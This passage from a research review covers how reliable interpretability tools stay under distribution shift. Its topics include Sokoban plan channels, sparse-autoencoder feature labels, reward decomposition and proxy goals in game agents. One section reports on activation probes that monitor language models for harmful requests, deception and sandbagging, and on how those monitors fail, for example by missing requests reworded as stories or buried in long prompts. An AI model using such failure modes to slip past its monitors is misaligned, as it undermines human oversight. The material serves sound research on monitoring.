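*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weak steering partly to the earlier probes having put weight on channels that were only correlated with the plan, as well as on channels that carried it. The researchers found that individual channels represent the plan directly, so they could do without probes. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Changing these channels altered the agent's next action as intended in 86% of cases for box moves and 53% for agent moves. The second figure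 is lower partly because the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was pushing one.

To confirm that these channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what each one had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 channels identified as carrying the plan cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 cut it by 41.3%.

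The paper also explains how the agent builds its plan. The network's weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from each box and backwards from each target. Walls produce negative numbers that spread back along a blocked path and erase it. Where two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The agent usually takes the shortest route because the network finishes constructing short routes sooner, though an observer might say that the agent prefers them. When the researchers set up a level with a route of 13 squares and a route of 7, and started the agent with both plans two squares from completion, it chose the longer route.

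### Larger boards than in training

The agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls, and its final stage accepts only that size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with probes, fitted on ordinary levels, that read the next action from the channels. They then ran the modified agent on puzzles of various sizes.

| Board | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Within the training size | 221 of 486 (45%) |
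| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The fall from 45% to 13% does not measure how well the probes transfer, because larger puzzles are probably harder anyway. But the probes chose every action, so each solved level shows they could read usable moves on a board larger than any in training. The agent also solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 and failed on every larger one, no matter how much extra time it had to think.

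Taufeeque and colleagues found the cause in their 2025 paper. The numbers in the path channels shrink as a path gets longer, and on a 40-by-40 board the plan faded out after 10 to 15 squares. In training, boxes and targets were never far apart, so the network only needed weights strong enough for short paths. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, the agent could solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40-by-40 level that it had failed before. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix shows that this value can trap the plan in a loop.

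The explanation of the agent's channels seems to have stayed valid on large boards, even though the agent failed there. A fading path still meant that the agent had no complete plan, and a repair based on this reading worked. That is better evidence than most explanations have after distribution shift, although the researchers designed the repair after seeing the failure.

The account does not explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why slightly changing an obstacle's shape or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses. The researchers found similar channels and weights in four more agents trained from other random seeds, but all five had the same design and played the same game. The experiments also did not separate the intended goal from a proxy goal. The maze-solving network provides more direct evidence on the separate question of whether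 internal representations can forecast an agent's goal.

### When a feature's label is too broad

An ordinary probe mixes all the numbers in a layer, so it is hard to see what it relies on. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of stand-in network mentioned earlier that rebuilds activations from a large set of features, may help. Researchers label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. A probe built from a few labelled features should be easier to check for correlates, and one might hope it would also be more reliable after a shift.

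In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a language model, Gemma-2-9B, for eight classification tasks. They then tested the probes on altered text, such as text translated into another language or text with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. The probes built from sparse autoencoder features often generalized worse than ordinary probes on the raw activations.

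The researchers first suspected that the probes were relying on features that only correlate with the concept. They used language models to describe eight features for each of three tasks and rank them by relevance, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC of two of the three probes, by 0.024 and 0.052. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gains were small compared with the drop caused by the shift.

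For one task, the probe had to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The most relevant feature had a label that seemed exactly right, "mentions of living rooms". Alone, it scored an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. When the researchers gave the model the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French one.

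The label was true of every English example but too broad for the feature. The model may represent French living rooms with another feature, or it may have no single feature for living rooms in general. A probe trained on the French sentences would show whether the information was still present, and a search for features active in both languages would show whether the model represented any of it the same way in both. Kantamneni and colleagues do not report either test for this feature.

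They also found a feature that clearly tracked a correlate of the concept. It distinguished text written by ChatGPT from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. An ordinary probe also responded to punctuation.

Other features generalize much further than their training would suggest. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, using a sparse autoencoder trained only on text. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Many others responded to the same concept in several languages. The researchers chose their main examples for being easy to interpret, so the examples do not show how common such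 features are. The two studies used different models and autoencoders, which may explain some of the contrast. In both studies, the label alone was not enough to tell how far the feature generalized.

### Probes that monitor language models

Developers want to use probes to monitor language models because a probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it needs little extra compute. In most of these experiments, the probe classifies a text or a conversation rather than following an agent through a long task, but they measure the effect of a shift more directly than the Sokoban experiments do.

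In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on requests from the same collections as the training data, but they recognized between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections.

The researchers then tested whether the probes were reading a correlate of harmfulness. They replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent and kept the phrasing, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When the researchers reworded the same innocent requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% in the collections they report. The rewording changed the probes' output even though the requests were equally harmless. The probes also misclassified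 as harmful 40% to 80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process.

Accuracy can exaggerate a probe's failure because it depends on the threshold for calling a request harmful. If every unfamiliar request scores lower, accuracy can fall sharply even when the harmful requests still score above the harmless ones. AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking.

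In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested probes for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them by AUC. They trained the probes on role-played deception and tested them on other kinds, including sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) and false reports about insider trading. They also reduced the activations to the 100 directions along which the role-play data varied most, and fitted some probes using only a few of these.

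| Probe | AUC on insider-trading reports | AUC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on role-play, using all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Fitted on role-play, with directions chosen by their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Fitted on role-play, with directions chosen using labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Fitted on the new data itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The bottom row shows that the information was still present after the shift. The row above it shows that a probe fitted only on role-play could read most of it if it used the right 15 or so directions. The model therefore represented much of the difference between honesty and deception the same way in both settings, and the ordinary probe had relied on directions specific to role-play.

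Choosing those directions required labelled examples of the new kind of deception, so the method can diagnose the failure but could not have prevented it. The remedy in the second row needed no such examples. Instead, a language model read the role-play texts at the two extremes of each direction and judged whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. This recovered 78% of the lost performance on insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars did not steer the probed model, so it is unknown whether any of these directions influences deceptive behaviour.

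*Rift* (2026), by contrast, reports that a deception probe built on the Qwen model also detects deception in two other model families, and that such probes transfer across prompt formats and languages. The probes still transferred across languages when honest prompts were padded to the length of the prompts for lying. These results may be compatible with Yoo and Skapars's, since changing the language of a lie is a different shift from changing the kind of deception.

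Probes for high-stakes requests also transferred fairly well. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on artificial conversations and tested them on six other datasets, mostly of real text. The average AUC was above 0.91, and adding as few as 32 labelled examples from a new setting improved the probes further. The researchers had removed training examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily, which may have made the probes less dependent on vocabulary.

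Some of the dependence remained. The best probe classified a harmless question about food delivery as high-stakes because it contained the word "emergency", and changed its answer when the researchers deleted the word. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes texts, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones. The language model GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned that model's particular criteria for high-stakes texts.

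### When the request is hidden in a long text

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on long prompts, in which a harmful request came before, after or in the middle of a large amount of code. The probes failed on the long prompts, but not because they had learned a correlate of the concept or because the representation had changed.

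| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over the whole prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention, trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

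The linear probe scores every token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the scores. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens gets only 1/9,000 of the weight in that average. The probe in the second row is also linear but takes the highest value of a moving average, and it catches nearly all the long attacks. The activations at the harmful words evidently still carried the signal, but averaging over the whole prompt had diluted it. False alarms rose, however, because a long prompt gives harmless passages more chances to score highly by accident.

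Attention probes learn which tokens to give more weight. Training one on long prompts solved both problems but took 22 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues got similar results by training a new design only on short prompts. This probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. They chose it for further experiments, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses to monitor Gemini.

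The new design did not solve the problem of disguised requests. When the researchers had a language model rewrite short attacks as stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them.

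## Do reward-decomposition explanations still account for the agent's choices?

Researchers fit concept probes after training, so they can fit a probe to the wrong thing. Reward decomposition avoids that risk because the agent learns the parts of the explanation along with the task and chooses actions by adding those parts up.

The designer first splits the reward into named types. Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, used such types to explain programs that learn some of their own decisions. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, developed the idea for reinforcement learning agents more generally. If C is the set of types, the reward for taking action a in state s is the sum of R_c(s, a) over all c in C. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect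 from taking a and then following the policy, with later rewards counting for less. It splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose an agent in a dungeon can take action A or action B, and its reward has three types.

| | Chest | Damage | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 6 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Action B | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| A minus B | 3 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row, without its total, the reward difference explanation. It lists A's advantages and disadvantages compared with B.

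Their minimal sufficient explanation shortens this list. Its first part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. The disadvantages here add up to 1.5 and the chest component is worth 3, so the set contains only the chest. The second part is the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every advantage in the first part necessary. To find it, one drops the smallest of those advantages and looks for disadvantages that add up to more than what is left. Dropping the chest leaves nothing, so one disadvantage is enough, and the rule selects the larger one, damage. The explanation is then "A gets more from chests, which outweighs the extra damage". With three components, this shortens the list only a little, but Juozapaitis and colleagues mention a Dota 2 agent whose reward had more than ten types.

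### Reproducing a choice and forecasting its result

The table can support the claim that the agent chose A because A had the higher total. It can also support a separate claim, that A will actually earn about 6 points from chests and lose about 1 point to damage.

If the agent always takes the action with the highest total, the first claim is true in any environment. Someone who recomputes the components in a new level gets the same numbers that the agent adds up and compares. Saliency maps and probes don't offer this guarantee.

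However, the guarantee does little to help predict behaviour. Anyone who can compute the totals in a new level can already tell the agent's next action without splitting them into components. To predict behaviour in levels where nobody has run the network, a reader has to generalize from the training explanations, perhaps to "it goes wherever it expects the most from chests". This is the same step from local to global explanation that causes problems with saliency maps.

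The second claim depends on estimates the agent learned in training. Suppose the monsters near A's chest now do four times as much damage but look the same. The agent still computes 4 for A and 2.5 for B, and chooses A. The explanation still reproduces this choice, but A will bring only 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 point, so B would have been better.

The components can also be wrong when the total is right. If the network's estimates for A in an unfamiliar level were 3 for chests, 2 for damage and −1 for time, the total would still be 4, although damage can never earn points. Juozapaitis and colleagues found this kind of error during training, when one of their agents learned large positive values for reward components that were always penalties. They traced the error to the optimizer and doubted that anyone would have noticed it without the decomposition.

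Even in the training environment, the forecast depends on how the agent learned its components. After each step, training moves Q_c(s, a) towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward of type c just received, γ is the discount on later rewards, and s′ is the next state. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three methods that differ in their choice of the next action, a′.

| Method | Next action a′ | Whose future the components describe |
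|---|---|---|
| drQ | The action with the highest total | The agent that always takes the highest total |
| HRA | The best action for component c alone | A different imaginary agent for each component |
| drSARSA | The action taken in training, which is sometimes random | The agent while it is still exploring |

The drQ algorithm provably converges to the correct components when the agent stores a separate value for every state and action. The proof does not cover neural networks, and values that are correct in the training environment may be wrong in others.

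In a small grid with gold, treasure and cliffs, an HRA agent standing directly below the treasure moved right into a wall and stayed there until the episode ended. Its gold component predicted reward as if the agent would go for the gold next, while its treasure component predicted reward as if the agent would still take the treasure. The components correctly reproduced the agent's choice to move into the wall, but they predicted rewards that it never collected.

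*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a milder version of the problem in a drSARSA agent. The agent controlled a tank and lost points for damaging friendly units, which it sometimes attacked at random while exploring in training. After training, it stopped exploring and seemed to attack friendly units only when it had no other option. Yet its friendly-damage component still predicted heavy losses, even for attacks on enemies. Switching off exploration, which resembles the policy-implementation shift in Wibowo and colleagues' taxonomy, was enough to make that component misleading.

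### How value estimates behave after a shift

Research on value estimates that aren't split by reward component suggests that larger shifts could do more harm. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) took an agent that had learned to drive from recorded data and tested it on a simulated roundabout with familiar kinds of vehicles in new combinations. The agent's action values stayed close to those for familiar traffic instead of following the rewards it then collected, which Duan and colleagues interpret as a sign of memorization.

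They did not split the agent's values into components. But an error in the total must come from at least one component, so a decomposition would also have contained an error.

The size of the error may depend on the critic's design. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared a generative critic with a conventional one for training a language model to solve problems. The generative critic was only modestly more accurate on the training problems, but its error was more than 50% lower on a set of harder mathematics problems. The conventional critic's estimates evidently relied more on features specific to the training problems.

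A change in the reward itself is easier to analyse. If an agent learned separate components for obstacles and moves in Wibowo and colleagues' grid and was frozen before the reward changed, those components would then overstate the obstacle penalty tenfold and understate the move penalty a thousandfold.

### Agents with a separate actor

With an actor-critic agent, even the first claim can fail. The actor chooses the action, but the decomposition describes the critic's estimates, and the two can diverge, as they did in the CoinRun agent that ran through the end wall. Many critics also estimate only the value of the current situation and give no separate values for A and B, so the difference between them can't be calculated.

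*Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot system whose critic is split into a task part and a grasp part. Two separate actors learn from weighted combinations of these parts. The split is meant to speed up learning, not to explain the robot's behaviour. Reading the two parts as reasons for a movement assumes that the actors have learned to follow them.

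Some designs tie the actor and critic more closely together. In *Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026), both are weighted sums of learned components, with the same weights G_k for the current state s and goal g:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ G_k(s, g) φ_k(s, a)

μ(s, g) = Σ G_k(s, g) Y_k(s)

Here μ is the action taken, φ_k is a component of the value and Y_k is a component of the action. Because the two sums share weights, the same components are active in both. But φ_k and Y_k are separate functions, so after a shift the action could still differ from the one the critic values most. The components also have no names, so a person would have to work out what each one stands for.

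### A goal that was never rewarded

A decomposition can reveal a proxy goal if the designer rewarded it. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a spacecraft, giving it 100 points for a safe landing and smaller "shaping" rewards to guide learning, such as one for being close to the landing pad. They expected that near the pad the agent would mostly be trying not to crash. But the minimal sufficient explanation there consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, as it generally did elsewhere. This is useful to know before changing the environment, because an agent that relies on its distance to the pad might fail where distance is a poor guide to a safe landing.

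The Keys and Chests game of Langosco and colleagues is harder to explain in this way. The agent explores a maze, collecting keys and using one to open each chest. It earns a reward only for opening chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key was worth fetching, but test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen and ignored the remaining chests for the rest of the episode.

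Langosco and colleagues did not decompose the reward, and their agents had a separate actor. The explanation analysed here is therefore hypothetical, for an agent that behaved the same way but chose the action with the highest total. The reward has one type, so the explanation has one entry, "chests".

In training, the agent often has no key and cannot open anything. Walking to a key brings it closer to opening a chest, so the explanation would correctly show a high chest value for that action. A reader would reasonably conclude that the agent fetches keys to open chests.

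Now suppose that keys are plentiful. The agent holds two keys and stands beside the last chest, which is worth 1 point if opened now. A spare key lies three steps away, and each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. Fetching the key first takes six steps there and back, so the chest would then be worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. An agent that still walks to the key must estimate that doing so is worth more than 1, perhaps 1.3. The explanation would be "it prefers the key because it expects 0.3 more from chests".

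In both cases, the explanation gives the chest reward as the reason the agent walks to the key. The goal of collecting keys would appear only as an overestimate of the chest reward. A careful reader might notice that an estimate of 1.3 is impossible when the last chest is worth 1. But estimates of 0.5 for the key and 0.4 for the chest would both be possible, and the reader could find the error only by working out each action's true value.

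Adding an entry for keys would not solve the problem. Keys never earned a reward, so the entry's correct value is zero everywhere, and training would push it towards that. Methods that choose the entries automatically have the same limit if they start from the reward. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model rewrites the reward function's code to return named parts. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) learns the parts from experience, but requires them to add up to the original reward.

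A more promising approach is to predict outcomes that carry no reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) predicts future events as well as rewards, broken down by time. Applied to Keys and Chests, it could estimate how many keys the agent will pick up. *VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) instead fits a value estimate to features of the state. In a game where a taxi must collect and deliver a passenger, it identified having the passenger on board as a subgoal. Either method could show that keys matter to the agent's behaviour or value estimates. But on training levels, keys would matter whether the agent collected them for their own sake or to open chests.

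### What people learn from the components

User studies have tested whether reward decompositions help people understand an agent, but none of the main ones changed the environment. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, 124 people without training in AI watched the tank make 14 decisions and predicted before each one which of four objects it would attack. They then saw its choice and, depending on their group, a bar chart of six reward components, saliency maps, both or neither.

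This design comes close to measuring predictive validity. Participants predicted each of the agent's decisions before seeing its explanation, so they could use only what they had learned from earlier decisions. The group without explanations provides a baseline. But all the decisions came from the same game with the same rules.

The reward bars did not consistently improve predictions, and no group got better over the 14 decisions. At one decision, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted wrongly. At another, the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of saving a friendly unit. Of the 19 people who predicted this, 68% had seen the bars, but this is weak evidence that the bars helped, since two of the four groups had them. At three decisions, the people with both kinds of explanation did worst and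 those with neither did best.

The bars were more helpful when participants had to describe how the agent worked. People who had seen them gave significantly better descriptions than those who had not (p = 0.012). Only eight people noticed the agent's exaggerated fear of friendly damage, which the researchers called "paranoia", and all eight had seen the bars. But of the separate groups, only the one given both bars and saliency maps did significantly better than the group with no explanation. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, adds that the combination imposed a disproportionately high mental load.

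Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a clearer benefit on a different task. They trained agents with different priorities in a highway simulator and in Pacman. After screening, 127 people judged the highway agents and 159 judged the Pacman agents. Participants saw either important moments or randomly sampled ones, with or without reward bars, and said which of two reward types each agent prioritized. The bars improved accuracy significantly in both games. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The share of correct answers about this agent was as follows.

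| Moments shown | Without reward bars | With reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly sampled | 18% | 44% |
| Important | 26% | 55% |

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the explanation unusually well, because the bars display the quantities that participants had to compare. For Pacman, the researchers determined the correct answers partly from the agents' own action values, so the answers and the explanations were not independent. They also trained their agents with HRA. They say the decomposition reflects the agent's true decision-making policy. That is right about the agent's choice, but the decomposition may not correctly predict what happens next, as the agent that walked into the wall shows.

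Splitting reward by time instead of by type gives a forecast that is easier to check. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can take a path with four coins worth 1 point each or one with a treasure worth 4. The two action values are close, at 3.52 and 3.26, but one consists of four small rewards and the other of a single late one. The forecast was wrong if it predicted a coin on the next step and none arrived.

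People still struggled to infer goals from such forecasts. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pacman agents on four different rewards and asked 100 people which goal an agent had. Participants shown a summary of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the gain came from the agent rewarded for losing a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time, probably because only its forecasts included negative rewards. For the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%. Overall accuracy was 53.0% with a video of similar moments from the agent's training and 22.5% with a saliency map.

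Towers and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named the reward used in training. That is reasonable when the agent has learned the intended goal, but "opens chests" would then have been the correct answer for the Keys and Chests agent, which had learned a different goal.

### An experiment that would test it

No published study appears to have measured how well reward decompositions from training levels predict an agent's choices on shifted levels. The version of Keys and Chests built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues would suit such an experiment. It has mazes on a 13-by-13 grid with up to ten keys and ten chests, a reward of 1 for each chest, and an explicit proxy goal that also values keys. Most levels with ten keys and three chests approximately distinguish the two goals.

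Researchers could train two groups of drQ agents, each with many random seeds, on levels with three keys and ten chests. They would reward the first group only for chests and the second for both chests and keys. The reward decomposition would have separate entries for keys and chests in both groups. The key entry should show that agents in the second group value keys. If it didn't, the method would have failed at an easier task than detecting an unrewarded goal.

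The researchers would then write down forecasts based only on explanations from training levels. They would freeze the agents and test them in mazes with ten keys and three chests, at junctions where a spare key and a chest the agent can already open lie in opposite directions. A suitable baseline would forecast that the agent goes to the nearest key, as it usually did in training. To test the second claim, they would compare each component with the rewards of that type the agent later collected, on both training and shifted levels.

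The agents would first have to be competent and to misgeneralize. Langosco and colleagues' agents did both, but they learned by a different method. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) reports that in Heist, the game Langosco and colleagues adapted, agents' scores on unseen levels were indistinguishable from chance. It also reports that in Procgen more generally, scores depended heavily on how an agent turned its outputs into actions. One policy scored 5.1 times chance on unseen levels when it sampled its actions, but below chance when it always took the most probable one. The new experiment therefore needs a random agent for comparison and an exact description of how the trained agents choose their actions.

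If the analysis of Keys and Chests is right, then while the first group's agents walked to spare keys, their key entries would stay near zero and their chest entries would be too high. The forecast "it goes to a chest once it has a key" would then do worse than the baseline. Repeating the experiment with actor-critic agents would show how much accuracy drops when the component values no longer determine the action.

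## Does training on more varied levels make explanations more reliable?

In CoinRun, the coin never moved during training, so "it seeks the coin" and "it moves right" fit the training record equally well. More varied training levels look like an obvious remedy. Hilton and colleagues suggested in 2020 that variety also makes a network's features easier to interpret.

The readable patterns in the CoinRun agent's third layer correspond to whole objects. The earlier layers seem to contain mostly memorized combinations of colours, and the later ones hard-to-interpret mixtures of objects. CoinRun's level generator also works with whole objects, rearranging them from level to level, but it uses only a handful of images and never changes the rules.

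This led Hilton and colleagues to the diversity hypothesis: a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training is varied enough at that level. The "only if" half is based on the risk of overfitting, since a network can master a few game levels by memorizing them, using features that may not mean anything on other game levels. The "if" half is weaker, because a network may never develop a feature that its task does not require. Hilton and colleagues expected it to hold very often, but not always.

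### Counting readable features

To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 CoinRun levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Their interface extracted eight features from each agent. Two researchers independently judged how interpretable each feature was, based on whether it consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the critic's estimate made sense. Background objects, for example, should not affect that estimate.

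| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (two agents) | Features judged interpretable (range of four judgements) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62%, 64% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67%, 68% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 75%, 73% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90%, 90% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 98%, 97% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99%, 99% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99%, 99% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so training performance could not have revealed the differences between them. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly throughout each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps were left. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

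Hilton and colleagues admit several flaws. Nobody told the judges how many levels an agent had trained on, but they could partly guess it from how smooth the critic's estimate was. They also stopped judging once the trend seemed clear, which introduces selection bias. Their judgements were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

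A less subjective measurement supports the part about memorization. In *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023), the researchers trained agents on 200 levels of Procgen games, then trained a simple classifier to identify the current level from an agent's internal activations. It was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Two methods that made agents practise some levels more than others reduced this to 34% and 23%. Methods that left less information about the level in the activations also produced a smaller gap between scores on training and unseen levels.

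Another of Hilton and colleagues' experiments fits the hypothesis less well. They tried to generate images that would strongly activate a chosen unit. This technique works well on networks trained on photographs, but on the CoinRun network it mostly produced featureless clouds of colour. They then retrained the agent with randomly generated images for the game's objects, which added variety in visual detail, but the results did not noticeably improve. Their explanation is that CoinRun takes little visual skill, so the network can still rely on shortcuts based on a few pixels.

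### Readable features and the wrong goal

Hilton and colleagues explained one agent in detail, and its features were some of the most readable of any game agent. When other researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran past it. Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents on 100,000 levels, the most in the table, and those agents ignored the coin too.

This shows that the number of levels is a poor measure of the variety that matters for goals. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the game's original design, in which the seed changes only what lies between the agent's starting point and the coin. A set of 100,000 levels therefore contains 100,000 arrangements of obstacles but no level that distinguishes one possible goal from another. This does not refute the diversity hypothesis, which concerns features rather than goals.

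A network needs to be trained on saws in many different surroundings to develop an interpretable feature for them. Researchers need levels where the coin isn't at the end to test whether an agent seeks coins, or to train it to seek them. A level generator can vary the surroundings widely and still put the coin at the end of every level.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* shows the same gap by examining a network's internals. In training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. In a middle layer, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese, even when the researchers put it elsewhere. Although these features are unusually easy to interpret, the agent still sometimes ignored the cheese and went to the top right corner.

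### Moving the coin during training

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Randomizing the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents skipped it on shifted levels, and larger shares helped more. They counted deaths and stuck agents separately from skipped coins to avoid mistaking a lack of skill for a wrong goal.

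To estimate how often an agent touches the coin by accident, they also calculated how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible would run into it. Even the agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than such a policy would. The coin may therefore have influenced them weakly, although they generally ran past it.

Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within only the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent still learned to find coins anywhere in a level. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues widened the region that held the cheese in training from a single square to size 16. Performance in fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Nobody seems to have established why a narrow range was enough in the coin game but not in the maze game.

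One factor may be how easily a network learns the proxy. In a gridworld version of the maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that usually lay on a dish. The mouse saw the maze as a stack of grids, with one marking the cheese and six marking the dish. When the researchers used only one grid for the dish, ordinary training became fairly robust even with few levels that separated the dish from the cheese. With more grids marking the dish, ordinary training was much more likely to produce a mouse that went for the dish.

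The order in which agents encounter varied levels may also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects in small mazes. Some agents had a single target, such as a red cross, while others trained on one target and then on a different one. When later offered pairs of objects, the agents trained on two targets still valued features that only the first target had. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one, so reversing the order of training could significantly change their final preferences.

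In this part of the study, each training maze contained only one object. The second-stage mazes had no crosses, so an agent that still preferred crosses lost no reward. The result shows that training on two goals in turn is no substitute for levels that force a choice between them, but it doesn't show that an old goal survives when training penalizes it.

### Searching for the levels that matter

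Mixing in random coins is easy when the designer already suspects that the coin's position matters. Usually nobody knows the proxy goal in advance, and levels that would expose it may be very rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore studied a form of training that searches for such levels automatically. It relies on regret, which is how much reward a policy π misses in a level θ:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

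Here V is the expected reward, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′.

Standard training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 maze out of 1,000, and finding it always earns 1 point. A mouse that seeks the cheese averages 1 point, and a mouse that heads for the corner averages 0.999 if it never finds cheese elsewhere. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce either mouse. More generally, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the levels distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly averages at most α below the best possible. Standard training may therefore produce a proxy-seeking agent whenever α is no larger than ε, the margin by which training falls short of the optimum.

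Minimax regret training adds an adversary, a program that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Against the corner-seeking mouse, it would choose only mazes where the cheese isn't in the corner, because the regret there is 1 instead of an average of 0.001. The agent is trained to minimise its worst-case regret. A perfect policy has zero regret in every level, so an agent within ε of the optimum has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. If the levels the agent meets later are among these, it can't lose much by pursuing a proxy there. This proof assumes the agent can see the whole level, and the guarantee is weaker if it can't.

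The adversary needs to search for mazes with high regret, not just low scores. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimized the agent's reward, typically about 80% of the mazes it stored for the cheese-in-the-corner task were impossible to solve, and the agents learned little. An impossible maze has zero regret because no policy could do better than the agent.

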